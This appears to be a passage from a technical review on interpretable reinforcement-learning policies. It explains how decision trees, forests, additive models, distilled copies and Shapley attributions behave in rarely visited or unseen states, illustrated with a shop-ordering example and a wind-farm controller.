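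They tested this with a simulated one-legged robot and DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions that score well on them. In one experiment, two agents learned from exactly the same data, which only one of them had collected. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. In a second experiment, a new agent learned from a million steps by a trained expert. It soon began to choose actions that the expert had not taken. Because the data contained no examples of how badly those actions turn out, the agent's value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task.

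Their remedy is to consider only actions that resemble those recorded in similar states, and pick the one with the highest estimate. In the example, excluding actions with fewer than 20 trials would leave the low and medium targets, and the program would choose the low one. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that for finite problems without randomness in the environment, a restricted version of Q-learning does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any recorded state.

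Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues did not restrict the choice in this way. They list overestimating the value of unobserved actions as a limitation of their method, and recommend keeping the learned policy close to what patients already did or starting from a policy that reflects a physician's advice. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about treatments with little support in the data, and uses conservative Q-learning, which lowers the value estimates for such treatments.

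Additive structure reduces the amount of data needed, but it can't replace data on an action nobody took. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, use additive value functions to estimate how well one policy would do from records of another. They prove a limit on the error that holds in every state, even when there are more features than observations, by assuming that the density of visits stays above some positive minimum across the whole state space. This assumption rules out regions that the recorded policy never visits. They also require enough variation in the data. This condition may fail, they say, if the recorded policy rarely takes a relevant action, a problem that a longer record from the same policy does not fix.

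## How decision trees behave beyond their data

A tree policy's tests divide the whole state space into boxes, one for each leaf, and the policy takes the same action in every state in a box. In a state that training never reached, it therefore takes the action that it learned from other states in the same box, however far away they are. An additive policy's output in such a state depends instead on how its curves continue.

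The shop's tree has four boxes. In the box for stock above 28 units, the tree orders 5 units. This box covers 72 stock levels, from 29 to a full shelf of 100, whatever yesterday's order was. Suppose training put 2,000 evenings in it, all with 29 to 35 units in stock. A manager who sees "2,000 visits" beside the box may conclude that the rule for 90 units has plenty of data behind it, but 65 of the 72 levels had no visits. The count doesn't show how the visits were spread across the box.

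Only the size of the shelf limits this box at the top. Small trees always have boxes like this, with sides left open because no test limits them. Each test on the way to a leaf limits at most one side of the leaf's box. A box in two features has four sides, so a leaf three tests deep leaves at least one open. Siems and colleagues trained a supply-chain policy with 33 inputs. A box in those inputs would have 66 sides, and a leaf three tests deep would leave at least 63 open. Smaller trees are easier to read, but their boxes extend further beyond the data.

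### A gap between 10 and 50

Suppose the shop also sells paint to a single builder, who takes 50 tins at a time, and new tins arrive overnight. At closing time there are either 0 to 10 tins on the shelf or 50 to 60. The trained policy orders 50 in the first case and nothing in the second, so a tree needs only one test to describe it. The rule "order 50 if there are at most 20 tins, otherwise order nothing" matches the policy on every recorded evening, and so does the same rule with 30 in place of 20.

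One day the builder takes only 30 tins and leaves 25 on the shelf. The shop orders nothing if it follows the tree with the cut-off at 20, and 50 tins if it follows the tree with the cut-off at 30. Forty whole-number cut-offs, from 10 to 49, fit the record. With 15 of them the shop orders nothing at 25 tins, and with the other 25 it orders 50.

Programs choose the cut-off by convention. Quinlan's *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* describes how C4.5, a widely used tree-building program, sorts the observed values and considers only the midpoint between each pair of neighbours. The score of a cut-off depends only on which cases fall on each side, so every cut-off between 10 and 50 would score the same, and C4.5 picks 30. If the record also included one evening with 36 tins and no order, the midpoint would move to 23. The action at 25 tins would then change from ordering 50 to ordering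 nothing, even though the extra evening shows only that 36 tins were enough.

Growing many trees on resampled data doesn't reveal the ambiguity, because the trees mostly share the convention. Numata and Tanaka (2020) point out in *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* that cut-offs may still cluster at the midpoint of a gap when many trees are combined. Nearly all the trees could then give the same answer for 25 tins with no data to support it. This is a problem for anyone who uses disagreement between models as a warning.

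Numata and Tanaka draw each cut-off at random from a bell curve centred on the midpoint, whose standard deviation is the gap's width divided by 2k. In most of their experiments k is 5, which for the paint gives a standard deviation of 4 tins. About 11% of trees would have a cut-off below 25. With k at 3, about 23% would. The trees now disagree, which better reflects the uncertainty, but the amount of disagreement depends on k and is no evidence of how many tins the builder will want.

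### Rules that rest on few evenings

A tree can also have boxes that are too small. The leaf "stock above 28, yesterday's order above 24, delivery on a Tuesday: order 12" looks like a learned exception, but it may be based on only three evenings of data. Programs find such rules partly because they try so many cut-offs. Quinlan's revised version of C4.5 penalizes a test on a numerical feature more heavily the more cut-offs the feature offers. When Quinlan added 20 irrelevant features to each of 20 datasets, the revised program's trees were on average a third smaller than the old program's and made about 10% fewer errors. But on the smallest of the original datasets, which had 57 cases, the revision raised the error rate from 16.7% to 19.1%.

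scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a guide to a popular software library, recommends pruning a tree or setting a minimum number of cases per leaf. Pruning removes branches that add little accuracy. It remains common for policies: *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) copies a trained network into a tree and then shrinks the tree step by step.

These remedies can remove the rules that an overseer of rare events most wants to keep. Suppose that in a record of a million evenings, ten had more than 60 units in stock, and the policy correctly ordered nothing on all ten. A separate leaf for them improves the tree's accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points, so a pruning program will probably delete it, and a minimum of 20 cases per leaf would forbid it. Those evenings then fall into the box where the tree orders 5, a rule that is wrong for full shelves but appears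 to be supported by thousands of evenings. The pruning program uses only the counts, but a developer who knows why full shelves need no order can keep the leaf for that reason.

Trees are also unstable. The scikit-learn guide warns that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. If two features separate the cases almost equally well at the first test, a few extra cases can change which one the program picks, and every later test then applies to different groups of cases.

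How serious this looks depends on how one compares two trees. By one common measure, the share of cases to which both trees give the same answer, the two paint rules are identical because they agree on every recorded evening. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) instead matches the paths of two trees, measures the distance between them, and uses that distance to pick the most stable trees from a collection. Comparing paths can detect a moved cut-off even when no recorded case lies between its old and new positions. As with additive curves, though, a stable choice can still be arbitrary. A program that always splits at the midpoint may produce the paint rule with a cut-off of 30 every time.

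### Conditions that the decision does not need

To explain one action, a reader usually lists the tests on the path to its leaf, but some of those tests may be unnecessary. Suppose a policy stops ordering if any of ten alarms is on. A tree has to check the alarms one after another, so one of its paths stops ordering after finding alarms 1 to 9 off and alarm 10 on, although alarm 10 being on is enough. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) that every tree that represents this kind of rule exactly has such a path.

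Unneeded conditions are common in practice too. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) finds one in a textbook example with only two features and three leaves. Izza and colleagues also examined published trees from programs designed to find the best small tree, and 55% to 75% of the paths contained at least one unneeded condition. One path in these trees tested five features when two were enough. They also give fast algorithms that remove the extra conditions until removing any more could change the decision.

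The shorter explanation is better for predicting the policy's output. A reader of the full path might think that the rule for alarm 10 no longer applies when alarm 3 is also on, but the policy stops in that case too. However, the shorter explanation can be a worse guide to the training data, because it can make the rule look much more widely tested than it was. "Alarm 10 on: stop" covers 512 combinations of the other nine alarms. If no two alarms ever went off together in training, the only one of those combinations that occurred was the one with all nine off, which is what the nine unnecessary conditions in the full path specify.

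### Forests, and leaves with slopes

Each tree in a random forest grows on a random resample of the data. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write the forest's average prediction as

prediction at x = w₁(x) Y₁ + w₂(x) Y₂ + … + wₙ(x) Yₙ

The Ys are the outcomes in the training data. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so a forest's predictions stay between the lowest and highest outcomes it trained on. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, add that with a single feature, the weights are the same at every point beyond the largest observation. Averaging smooths the steps where there are data, but beyond the data a forest's predictions are as flat as a single tree's. If its stock data end at 35 units, a forest makes the same prediction for 36 units as for 90.

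This is a handicap when outcomes follow a trend. Corn yields in Iowa have risen for decades as seeds and technology improved, but a forest cannot predict a record yield. When Zhang and colleagues used one to predict the 2015 yields, its error was slightly more than 10% higher than that of linear regression. To correct this, they first fit a linear model with *lasso*, a form of regression that drops weak features, and then train a forest on the remaining errors. Far outside the training data, the forest only adds a constant to the linear prediction. The combination beat a plain forest in all six of their simulated settings, by the largest margins when the test cases lay outside the training range.

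Another option is to fit a separate line in each leaf, as Numata and Tanaka do. In the shop, a line fitted to evenings with 29 to 35 units would also be used for evenings with up to 100. If a few odd orders tilted the line so that it was right at 32 units but one unit too high at 35, it would be about 19 units too high at 90. When Numata and Tanaka predicted how well 1,290 chemical compounds dissolve in water, their method was not significantly more accurate overall, although it did much better on one compound.

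Buriticá and Engelke compared four methods. The first was a plain forest. The second, a *local linear forest*, uses the forest's weights to fit a line near each point. The third, Shen and Meinshausen's engression, adds noise before the nonlinear function. The fourth, Buriticá and Engelke's own progression, re-expresses each value by how extreme it is within its own distribution. It then fits a line on that scale near the edge of the data and converts the result back to the original scale, where the line can become a curve.

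Buriticá and Engelke first trained each method on 1,000 points from a square-root, a quadratic and a cubic function, and tested it far outside the usual range. The plain forest's predictions stayed constant there, and it did badly. The local linear forest did much better but could not follow the curves of the quadratic and cubic functions. Engression and progression did best, though engression seemed to rise too slowly on the cubic function and progression too fast on the quadratic. With two features, they tried three changes: shifting the average of one feature, widening the spread of both and making them correlated. The plain forest had the largest errors every time, and progression had the smallest. On a five-feature function with an interaction, which breaks progression's additive assumption, engression did best in the two tests that shifted a feature's average.

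These results show that constant extrapolation is a poor choice for functions that keep rising or falling. All four test functions do, so a constant was bound to be wrong. If the outcome levelled off just past the data, as an order does once it reaches zero, the forest's predictions could be the most accurate.

### When staying constant is the safer mistake

For a policy, the size of an error matters less than what happens next. With 90 units on the shelf and 20 on the way, the shop's tree wrongly orders 5. Sales still bring the closing stock down to about 80 units the next evening, then 65, 50 and 35, so the shop is back in a familiar state on the fourth evening. The cubic spline in the earlier comparison would have ordered 166 units in the same state.

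The tree recovers only because sales exceed 5 units a day. If roadworks close the street and sales stop, the shelf is full the next day, and 5 more units that don't fit arrive every morning. If sales jump to 100 a day, the shop cannot catch up, because the tree never orders more than 35. A constant action is the safer failure when the system moves back towards familiar states under that action, or moves away slowly enough for someone to step in. It is dangerous when the right response has to grow with the problem, as with braking or cooling.

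*Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* (2018) tested a forest of decision trees as a replacement for the part of a climate model that handles rising moist air. The forest was trained on one climate and failed in a warmer one, because its training data had no examples as hot as the new tropics. It could only respond to such air as if it were the hottest air in that data. The researchers could estimate the latitude where the failure began from the data's coverage alone, by finding where the average temperature in the warmer climate equals the highest average near the equator in the original one.

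### Trees trained directly as policies

Some methods train a tree on the reward itself, without a network to copy. One might hope that such a tree would have a considered action in every box. It does, but the considering follows the visits. By the formula from *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, making action *a* slightly more likely throughout a box changes the expected return in proportion to

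sum over all states s in the box of d(s) × Q(s, a)

Suppose that ordering 5 earns 2 more than ordering nothing in 1,999 of 2,000 visits to the shop's last box, and 100 less in the remaining visit, when 90 units are in stock. Over all 2,000 visits, ordering 5 still earns 3,898 more than ordering nothing.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, find the best tree of a given size for problems in which every transition probability and reward is known. Greedy programs, which choose one test at a time, can produce arbitrarily poor trees, and *SPOT* notes that finding the best tree policy is generally NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. Vos and Verwer hand the whole problem to an optimisation program, which maximises

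sum over all s and a of x(s, a) × R(s, a)

Here x(s, a) is the discounted number of times the tree takes action *a* in state *s*, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. If the tree never enters a state, x is zero there for every action, so the tree's choice in that state has no effect on the result. States that no policy can reach from the starting states are also removed, although the finished tree still has an action for them.

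Trees with at most seven tests came close to the best possible return in 8 of 13 problems, and the program proved 7 trees optimal for their size. "Optimal" here means a return within 0.01% of the proven limit. In a shop with steady profits, a mistake that costs ten days' profit once every 100,000 days would fit within that margin.

In Vos and Verwer's experiment on a 12-by-12 grid of slippery ice with holes, their optimised tree scored 0.68, on a scale where random moves score 0 and the best unrestricted policy scores 1. VIPER, which copies a trained policy into a tree, scored only 0.19. The policy it copied often went through the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its few leaves there, but its small tree never got that far and fell into holes on the left. Vos and Verwer call this wasted capacity, which is correct for an agent that always starts in the usual corner. They did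 not test other starting points, but if someone put the agent down on the right-hand side, the copied leaves might be useful, while the optimised tree's objective would not have favoured good moves there.

Even when every state is reachable, a small tree may choose poor actions in states it can mostly avoid. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze in which each move has a 10% chance of slipping. The best policy averages 12.8 steps and needs a tree four tests deep, while a tree two tests deep averages 13.3. The smaller tree avoids a staircase in the upper left corner and chooses bad moves on the rare occasions when the robot slips into it. The concentration of most of the bad moves in one corner matters more to an overseer than the extra half step on average.

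The method of Andriushchenko and colleagues can also search for a tree that reproduces a given policy. The tree only has to match the policy in states the policy reaches, and may do anything elsewhere. When a leaf names an action that is unavailable in the current state, the program picks at random among the available ones. This keeps trees small, but a reader who sees "up" at a leaf also has to know where "up" is possible. On a problem with 1.5 million states, the method cut a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. That figure doesn't show whether the loss is spread over many states or concentrated in a few.

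In the method by Topin and colleagues, the agent builds the tree as it acts. Before each real action, the agent has only a lower and an upper bound for each feature. It can check whether a feature is above some value, which tightens one bound but incurs a small penalty, or it can act. Each check becomes a test in the tree, and each real action becomes a leaf.

The penalty discourages tests that matter only in rare states. Suppose a test carries a penalty of 0.01 and would save 50 on one evening in 10,000. It saves 0.005 per evening on average, which is less than the penalty for running it every evening. If the agent runs it only when stock is above 28, which happens on one evening in 100, the average penalty falls to 0.0001 per evening, and the test is worth running. A small enough penalty avoids the problem but produces a larger tree.

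Training under a size limit has the advantage that the agent can account for what its tree cannot distinguish. Topin and colleagues tested this on a simulated three-lane road, where the first lane earned 10% less per unit of distance but had no potholes. When the tree was too shallow to dodge the potholes, their agent used the first lane. VIPER kept imitating an expert that could dodge them, and earned much less.

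The program that writes out the finished tree starts at the first question and runs the trained network to get its next action after each possible answer, then does the same for every further question. It follows both answers even if only one ever came up in training. The network's output for the other answer is an extrapolation, and the program writes it into the tree as an ordinary leaf.

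## Explanations made from outside the policy: simplified copies and feature attributions

A tree or a set of curves can also describe a policy without replacing it. The neural network still chooses the actions, and the readable model only imitates it. In a rarely visited state, training may have barely shaped the network's action, and the imitation adds a second uncertainty because the copy may give a different action.

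Developers make simplified copies of a policy by *distillation*. They run the original policy (the teacher), record its action in every state it visits, and train a simpler model (the student) to predict the action from the state. In states outside those records, the student's predictions depend on how its type of model extrapolates, regardless of what the teacher would do there.

### The same copy, different fidelities

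*Fidelity* is the degree to which student and teacher agree. For a policy with separate actions, it is a weighted average:

fidelity = sum over all states s of w(s) × (1 if both choose the same action in s, otherwise 0)

The weights w(s) add up to 1 and have to be chosen. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) follows the usual practice of weighting each state in proportion to how often the teacher visits it.

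Suppose a student matches its teacher throughout the most common 99% of visits and nowhere in the rarest 1%. Its fidelity is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0, or 99%. More generally, if fidelity is F, agreement on a group of states with total weight p can be as low as

1 − (1 − F) / p

or zero if that is negative. With F at 99%, agreement is at least 98% on a group that makes up half of all visits and at least 80% on one that makes up a twentieth, but there is no guarantee for the rarest hundredth. To guarantee 90% agreement on the rarest 0.01% of visits, fidelity would have to be 99.999%. A test on 10,000 visits could not establish that, since it would include only about one visit to those states.

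The same copy can get a very different score if the states are weighted differently. Suppose a copy agrees with the shop's policy at every stock level from 0 to 35 and at none from 36 to 100, and one evening in 10,000 ends above 35. Its fidelity is 99.99% if every evening counts equally, and 36% if every stock level does. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the developer also reports how the states were weighted.

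In one experiment by Qian and colleagues, a teacher network playing the Atari game MsPacman took the same action in every recorded state. Every student matched it, but Qian and colleagues point out that this result is uninformative. A student that always took that action would have perfect fidelity, yet a reader couldn't learn from it when the network might do something else.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee good results either. On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, a tree agreed with one teacher in 78% of states and earned 45.6% of the teacher's return, while logistic regression agreed in only 73% and earned 198.4% of it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example of how this can happen. The teacher walks left along a corridor and turns down at one spot to collect a large reward. A student that always goes left disagrees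 with the teacher only at that spot and gets nothing. A student that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but reaches a reward nearly as large at the other end.

Developers can also fit the student to unvisited states. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) constructed one state on the border between each pair of MsPacman's nine actions, 36 in all, and looked up the teacher's action in each. A rare action gets as many border states as a common one, which should help with rare behaviour, but the game may not be able to produce every constructed state. In *ReShap*, Qian and Zhao returned to using all the visited states.

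### VIPER

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER, the tree-copying program already mentioned, to give priority to states where a mistake is expensive. It extends DAgger, in which the student's own runs supply new states, and it uses the teacher's estimates Q(s, a) of the return from each action. It works as follows:

1. Run the teacher several times and record each state with the teacher's action.
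2. Give each recorded state the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the teacher's expected return from *s* and the minimum is over all actions. The weight is the loss from taking the worst action there.
3. Draw a new dataset from the record, picking states in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a decision tree to the new dataset.
5. Run the tree, look up the teacher's action in every state the tree reaches, add these to the record and return to step 2.
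6. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in cross-validation.

The weights can keep rules that pruning would otherwise delete. In the earlier record of a million evenings, ten had more than 60 units in stock. Suppose the worst order costs 2 on an ordinary evening and 400 on one of those ten. The ten evenings then have a total weight of 4,000, compared with about 2,000,000 for the rest. Weighting therefore raises their share of the data from 0.001% to 0.2%, which makes the program much more likely to give them their own leaf.

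The weights also make the counts in the tree misleading. If the new dataset has a million rows, about 2,000 of them are repeats of those ten evenings. A reader who sees 2,000 cases at that leaf could easily think the rule had been well tested, and a minimum of 20 cases per leaf would no longer prevent such a leaf.

VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's, but they can still be large. To play the Atari game Pong perfectly from positions and speeds instead of pixels, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes and DAgger needed one with 7,967. A VIPER tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes, far too many for a person to read.

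VIPER helps with states the teacher seldom visits but where a wrong action loses a lot of reward, like the ten full shelves. It also helps with states the teacher avoids but an imperfect copy reaches. For example, an early tree that orders too much will fill the shop's shelf, which adds evenings with 70 or 90 units to the record.

On those evenings, however, the tree learns from a teacher that hardly ever encountered them in its own training. If the teacher is the shop's additive policy, it orders 8 units with 90 on the shelf and 20 on the way, and the tree learns to do the same. After 500 such evenings, the tree's rule is based on plenty of data, but the action it copies is still based on almost none. The estimates that set the weights also rest on almost no data there. For teachers without such estimates, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability. The weight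 then depends on how small a probability the teacher gives its least likely action, which may have little to do with what that action would cost.

VIPER trains only on states that the teacher or one of the trees reaches. If the simulator doesn't include supplier mistakes, no ordering policy can produce one, and weighting has no effect on states that were never visited. VIPER can also miss states that the simulator allows. One small tree played a simplified Pong perfectly in 50 test games, but a formal check found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen.

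Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, make the opposite complaint, that some of the states VIPER adds may be ones the teacher never meets, yet they affect the structure of the tree. Their method uses only the teacher's own records and scores every action by its *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s). The student is therefore penalized less for a slightly wrong action than for a disastrous one, whereas VIPER treats all wrong actions in a state alike. The simplest version assumes that student and teacher visit much the same states, which may not hold for a small tree, so another version adds a penalty for each disagreement between them.

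The best method for an overseer depends on what the tree is for. A tree that will run the shop needs to handle the states its own errors lead to. If the tree will only explain the network that runs the shop, using leaves for those states means fewer are available to describe the network.

### A wind farm that corrects its own forecasts

The wind-farm controller by Bruninx and colleagues is a copy meant to replace the policy it was copied from. A Belgian wind farm commits in advance to a schedule of power deliveries, then pays or receives a price for the difference between scheduled and delivered power in each quarter-hour. When the grid has too much power, the price can fall below zero, and the farm can reduce its costs and help the grid by turning its turbines down. The farm learns the final price only afterwards, and a large farm's reaction can change it.

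Each minute, the controller uses five inputs to decide how far to depart from the schedule: the latest price estimate, a forecast of the grid's surplus or shortage, the farm's accumulated surplus or shortfall in the current quarter-hour, the estimated error in its power forecast, and the minute. The teacher was a network trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that encourages exploration by rewarding randomness in the actions. It trained on 200,000 simulated quarter-hours, using data from a 370-megawatt offshore farm. The researchers used the first 18 months of data from 2022 and 2023 for training and the last six for testing, and did not try the controller on the real farm.

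They copied the network into an explainable boosting machine with five single-feature curves and ten pairwise terms. Working with experts, they also built a smaller version with one curve and six pairwise terms. They measured fidelity with R² because the actions are continuous. R² is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy that does no better than always giving the network's average action. Costs are in euros per megawatt of capacity per quarter-hour.

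| Controller | R² | Average cost | Reduction | Costliest quarter-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 | – | 211.77 |
| Price threshold | – | 1.47 | 54% | 197.53 |
| Tree, depth 2 | 0.38 | 1.21 | 62% | 193.24 |
| Tree, depth 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 77% | 193.24 |
| Full EBM | 0.61 | 0.36 | 89% | 193.24 |
| Expert EBM | 0.57 | 0.63 | 80% | 193.24 |
| Expert EBM, weighted | 0.57 | 0.58 | 82% | 193.24 |
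| Original network | – | 0.21 | 93% | 195.85 |

The EBMs only roughly match the network. The full EBM's output differs from the network's by an average of 18% of the farm's capacity, or about 67 megawatts. But LightGBM, a boosted-tree program not designed to be readable, reached an R² of only 0.72, so the network is evidently hard to copy. The full EBM still achieved most of the network's savings.

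The weighted expert EBM cut the average cost by 82%, but the cost of the worst quarter-hour by only 9%. Some of the largest losses are unavoidable. If the wind brings less power than forecast and the price is positive, the farm can do little except produce what it can.

In the weighted version, the copy learns more from periods when the network earned more than a simple price-threshold rule. This is almost the reverse of VIPER, because a state where the network did badly counts for less, however much is at stake. The researchers also capped extreme values before computing the weights, which limits the influence of rare, very costly periods.

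The EBM turned the turbines down when the price was negative, as expected, but it did so much more sharply between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour than at prices on either side. This dip in the price curve looked wrong because Bruninx and colleagues had expected a stronger response to more negative prices. They found the same dip in the original network, so the copying had not caused it. They then found in the market data that the final price was more likely to end up negative when the estimated price lay in that interval.

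They suggest that other companies react only to prices below the interval, so inside it there is less risk of everyone reacting at once and overshooting. This is a conjecture, and their own price-threshold rule, calibrated on past data, reacts at −186, which is inside the interval. But the check supports the dip whatever its cause, and it was possible because the record includes what happened after such prices. For a price lower than any in the record, the EBM's curve would stay flat and there would be no outcomes to compare it with. The amount of data behind each part of the curves isn't given in the text or captions, so a reader cannot tell where such a check would stop working.

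The experts also replaced the learned effect of a farm's accumulated position, which is the difference between what it has delivered and what it was scheduled to deliver so far in the quarter-hour. In the full EBM, a farm with a shortfall reduced its output further, and one with a surplus raised it. This makes sense if the farm has turned its turbines down on purpose, because it continues the same strategy. But a shortfall can also come from weak wind, and the farm would then cut its output further whether or not the grid needed it. The experts' new term also depends on the forecast error, so that the farm responds to its accumulated position only when it has turned its turbines down on purpose.

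Reading the curve revealed this flaw, which a low R² could not have pointed to because the copy may well have reproduced the network correctly. The average cost rose from 0.36 to 0.63 in the expert version, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from this one replacement, because the experts also removed other effects. Their EBM is no longer just an explanation of the network, so an overseer who approves it should check that it is the controller the farm actually runs.

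### Attributions and impossible evenings

A feature attribution leaves the policy as it is and divides one of its outputs among the features. The Shapley value, introduced earlier, does this by averaging over every order in which the features can become known. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are known, the score of feature *i* among *n* features is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

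Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. The scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output.

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call Chen and colleagues' interventional version off-manifold and the observational version on-manifold. The manifold is the region where the data lie. Off-manifold scores fill in the unknown features from any recorded state, while on-manifold scores use only recorded states that share the known values.

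Suppose the shop has 32 units on the shelf tonight and 13 on the way, and the program compares this with a recorded evening that had 8 and 26. Both evenings are ordinary under the additive policy, which keeps the total between 33 and 47. To calculate off-manifold scores, the program must also query the policy on the two mixtures of these evenings. Now suppose a second policy is identical except that it orders 40 extra units whenever the total is below 30.

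| Stock | Yesterday's order | Does it occur? | Additive policy | With the extra rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13 | Tonight | 15 | 15 |
| 8 | 26 | Recorded | 26 | 26 |
| 32 | 26 | Never | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 13 | Never | 39 | 79 |

For the additive policy, raising stock from 8 units to 32 lowers the order by 24 in both comparisons, so stock scores −24 and yesterday's order scores +13. With the extra rule, stock scores −44 and yesterday's order +33. The two policies place the same order on every evening that occurs, but their explanations differ because the policies order differently on one evening that never occurs. With 33 inputs, as in the supply chain studied by Siems and colleagues, almost every combination in such a comparison is a mixture.

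Frye and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. The mixtures may be states in which a network's behaviour is arbitrary, and a developer can exploit them. They trained a network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. After the further training, the off-manifold score for sex fell to zero, while the on-manifold scores were similar for both networks.

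They also tested how well each version explains unusual cases. In most of their 10,000 simulated points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features read the opposite value. A detector classified every point correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the highest scores. The off-manifold version failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The on-manifold version failed far less often. Mixing two ordinary points often creates an outlier, so the off-manifold calculation included many artificial outliers.

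This strongly favours on-manifold scores when the distribution is known. Frye and colleagues knew it exactly because they wrote the formula that generated the data, but an overseer has to estimate it from a record that contains few rare states.

The case for off-manifold scores is that they describe how the policy itself responds to its inputs. Changing only the entry for sex would hardly affect the retrained network's output, so a score of zero is right. It would be wrong only if read to mean that men and women with typical records get the same predictions. On-manifold scores are also identical for any two policies that agree on all the data, so they can never reveal the shop's extra rule. Off-manifold scores are affected by that rule, but they combine the impossible evening with all the others, and a reader who sees +33 for yesterday's order would hardly guess the reason. An overseer who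 suspects such a rule would do better to query the policy directly at 8 and 13.

### What an attribution adds to a readable curve

For an additive policy, mixing states does no harm. If f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the off-manifold value of a set S is

v(S) = β + sum over j in S of fⱼ(xⱼ) + sum over j outside S of the average of fⱼ

where the averages are over the reference states. Revealing feature *i* changes only its own term, and by the same amount whatever S contains. The factors in the Shapley formula add up to 1, so

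φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ over the reference states

Each curve takes a single input, so it doesn't matter whether a combination of inputs ever occurred. Combinations matter, however, if the model has pairwise terms, as the wind farm's does, or if a later step caps the order.

The score still depends on which states were visited, because it subtracts the average over them. On the shop's ordinary evenings, the stock curve averages zero, so stock scores −12 when there are 90 units on the shelf. If the reference states all come from gluts with 35 to 90 units, the average might be −14 and the score +2. Stock would then seem to raise the order, although the policy is the same. The difference between two states' scores does not have this problem, because the average cancels.

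A score also doesn't show where on the curve the state lies. The stock curve is at −12 for both 32 and 90 units, so both get the same score when the reference states are the same. A manager who sees only the scores can't tell that 90 is far above the usual range, which the plot would show.

On-manifold scores for the same policy differ because correlated features share credit. Tonight, with 32 units on the shelf and 13 on the way, the off-manifold scores are −12 for stock and +7 for yesterday's order, with all ordinary evenings as the reference. Suppose daily sales are independent and average 20. Someone who knew only the stock would expect an order of 14, while someone who knew only yesterday's order would expect the average, 20. The actual order is 15, so the on-manifold score for stock is the average of 14 − 20 and 15 − 20, or −5.5. The score for yesterday's order is the average of 20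 − 20 and 15 − 14, or +0.5. The +7 better indicates what happens if someone changes yesterday's order in the program, and the +0.5 better indicates how much knowing yesterday's order helps in forecasting tonight's.

### Varied training and readable features

Copies and attributions are only as readable as the features they use. The trees that Qian and colleagues made for MsPacman contain tests such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81", where feature 13 is one of 16 numbers that a network extracts from the screen. A reader can follow this test without knowing what feature 13 represents.

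Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, looked for features with a recognisable meaning inside a network that plays CoinRun. They grouped the activity of a hidden layer into a few features, then used attribution to see how each one affected the network's estimate of success. Several corresponded to objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To test this, they edited the network to ignore the buzzsaw feature. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, buzzsaws caused failures in 32.20% of levels, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

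They found such features only after training on many different levels. This led them to the *diversity hypothesis*, that readable features tend to arise if, and only if, training is varied enough at the relevant level of detail. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the readable features were about objects. To test the idea, they varied the number of training levels and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged whether eight features from each network made sense. The table shows the averages of the researchers' ratings.

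| Training levels | Features judged readable | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

The trend is clear, but the ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features readable and the other judged 8.75% readable. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Adding more varied graphics also did not improve another method, which generates images that strongly activate a feature.

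Later evidence from image models is only indirectly relevant to the hypothesis. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine vision models and found that increasing model size or dataset size did not make them easier to interpret. This is mainly evidence against the idea that more data is enough to make a model interpretable, since a larger collection of photographs is not necessarily more varied and none of these models was a policy.

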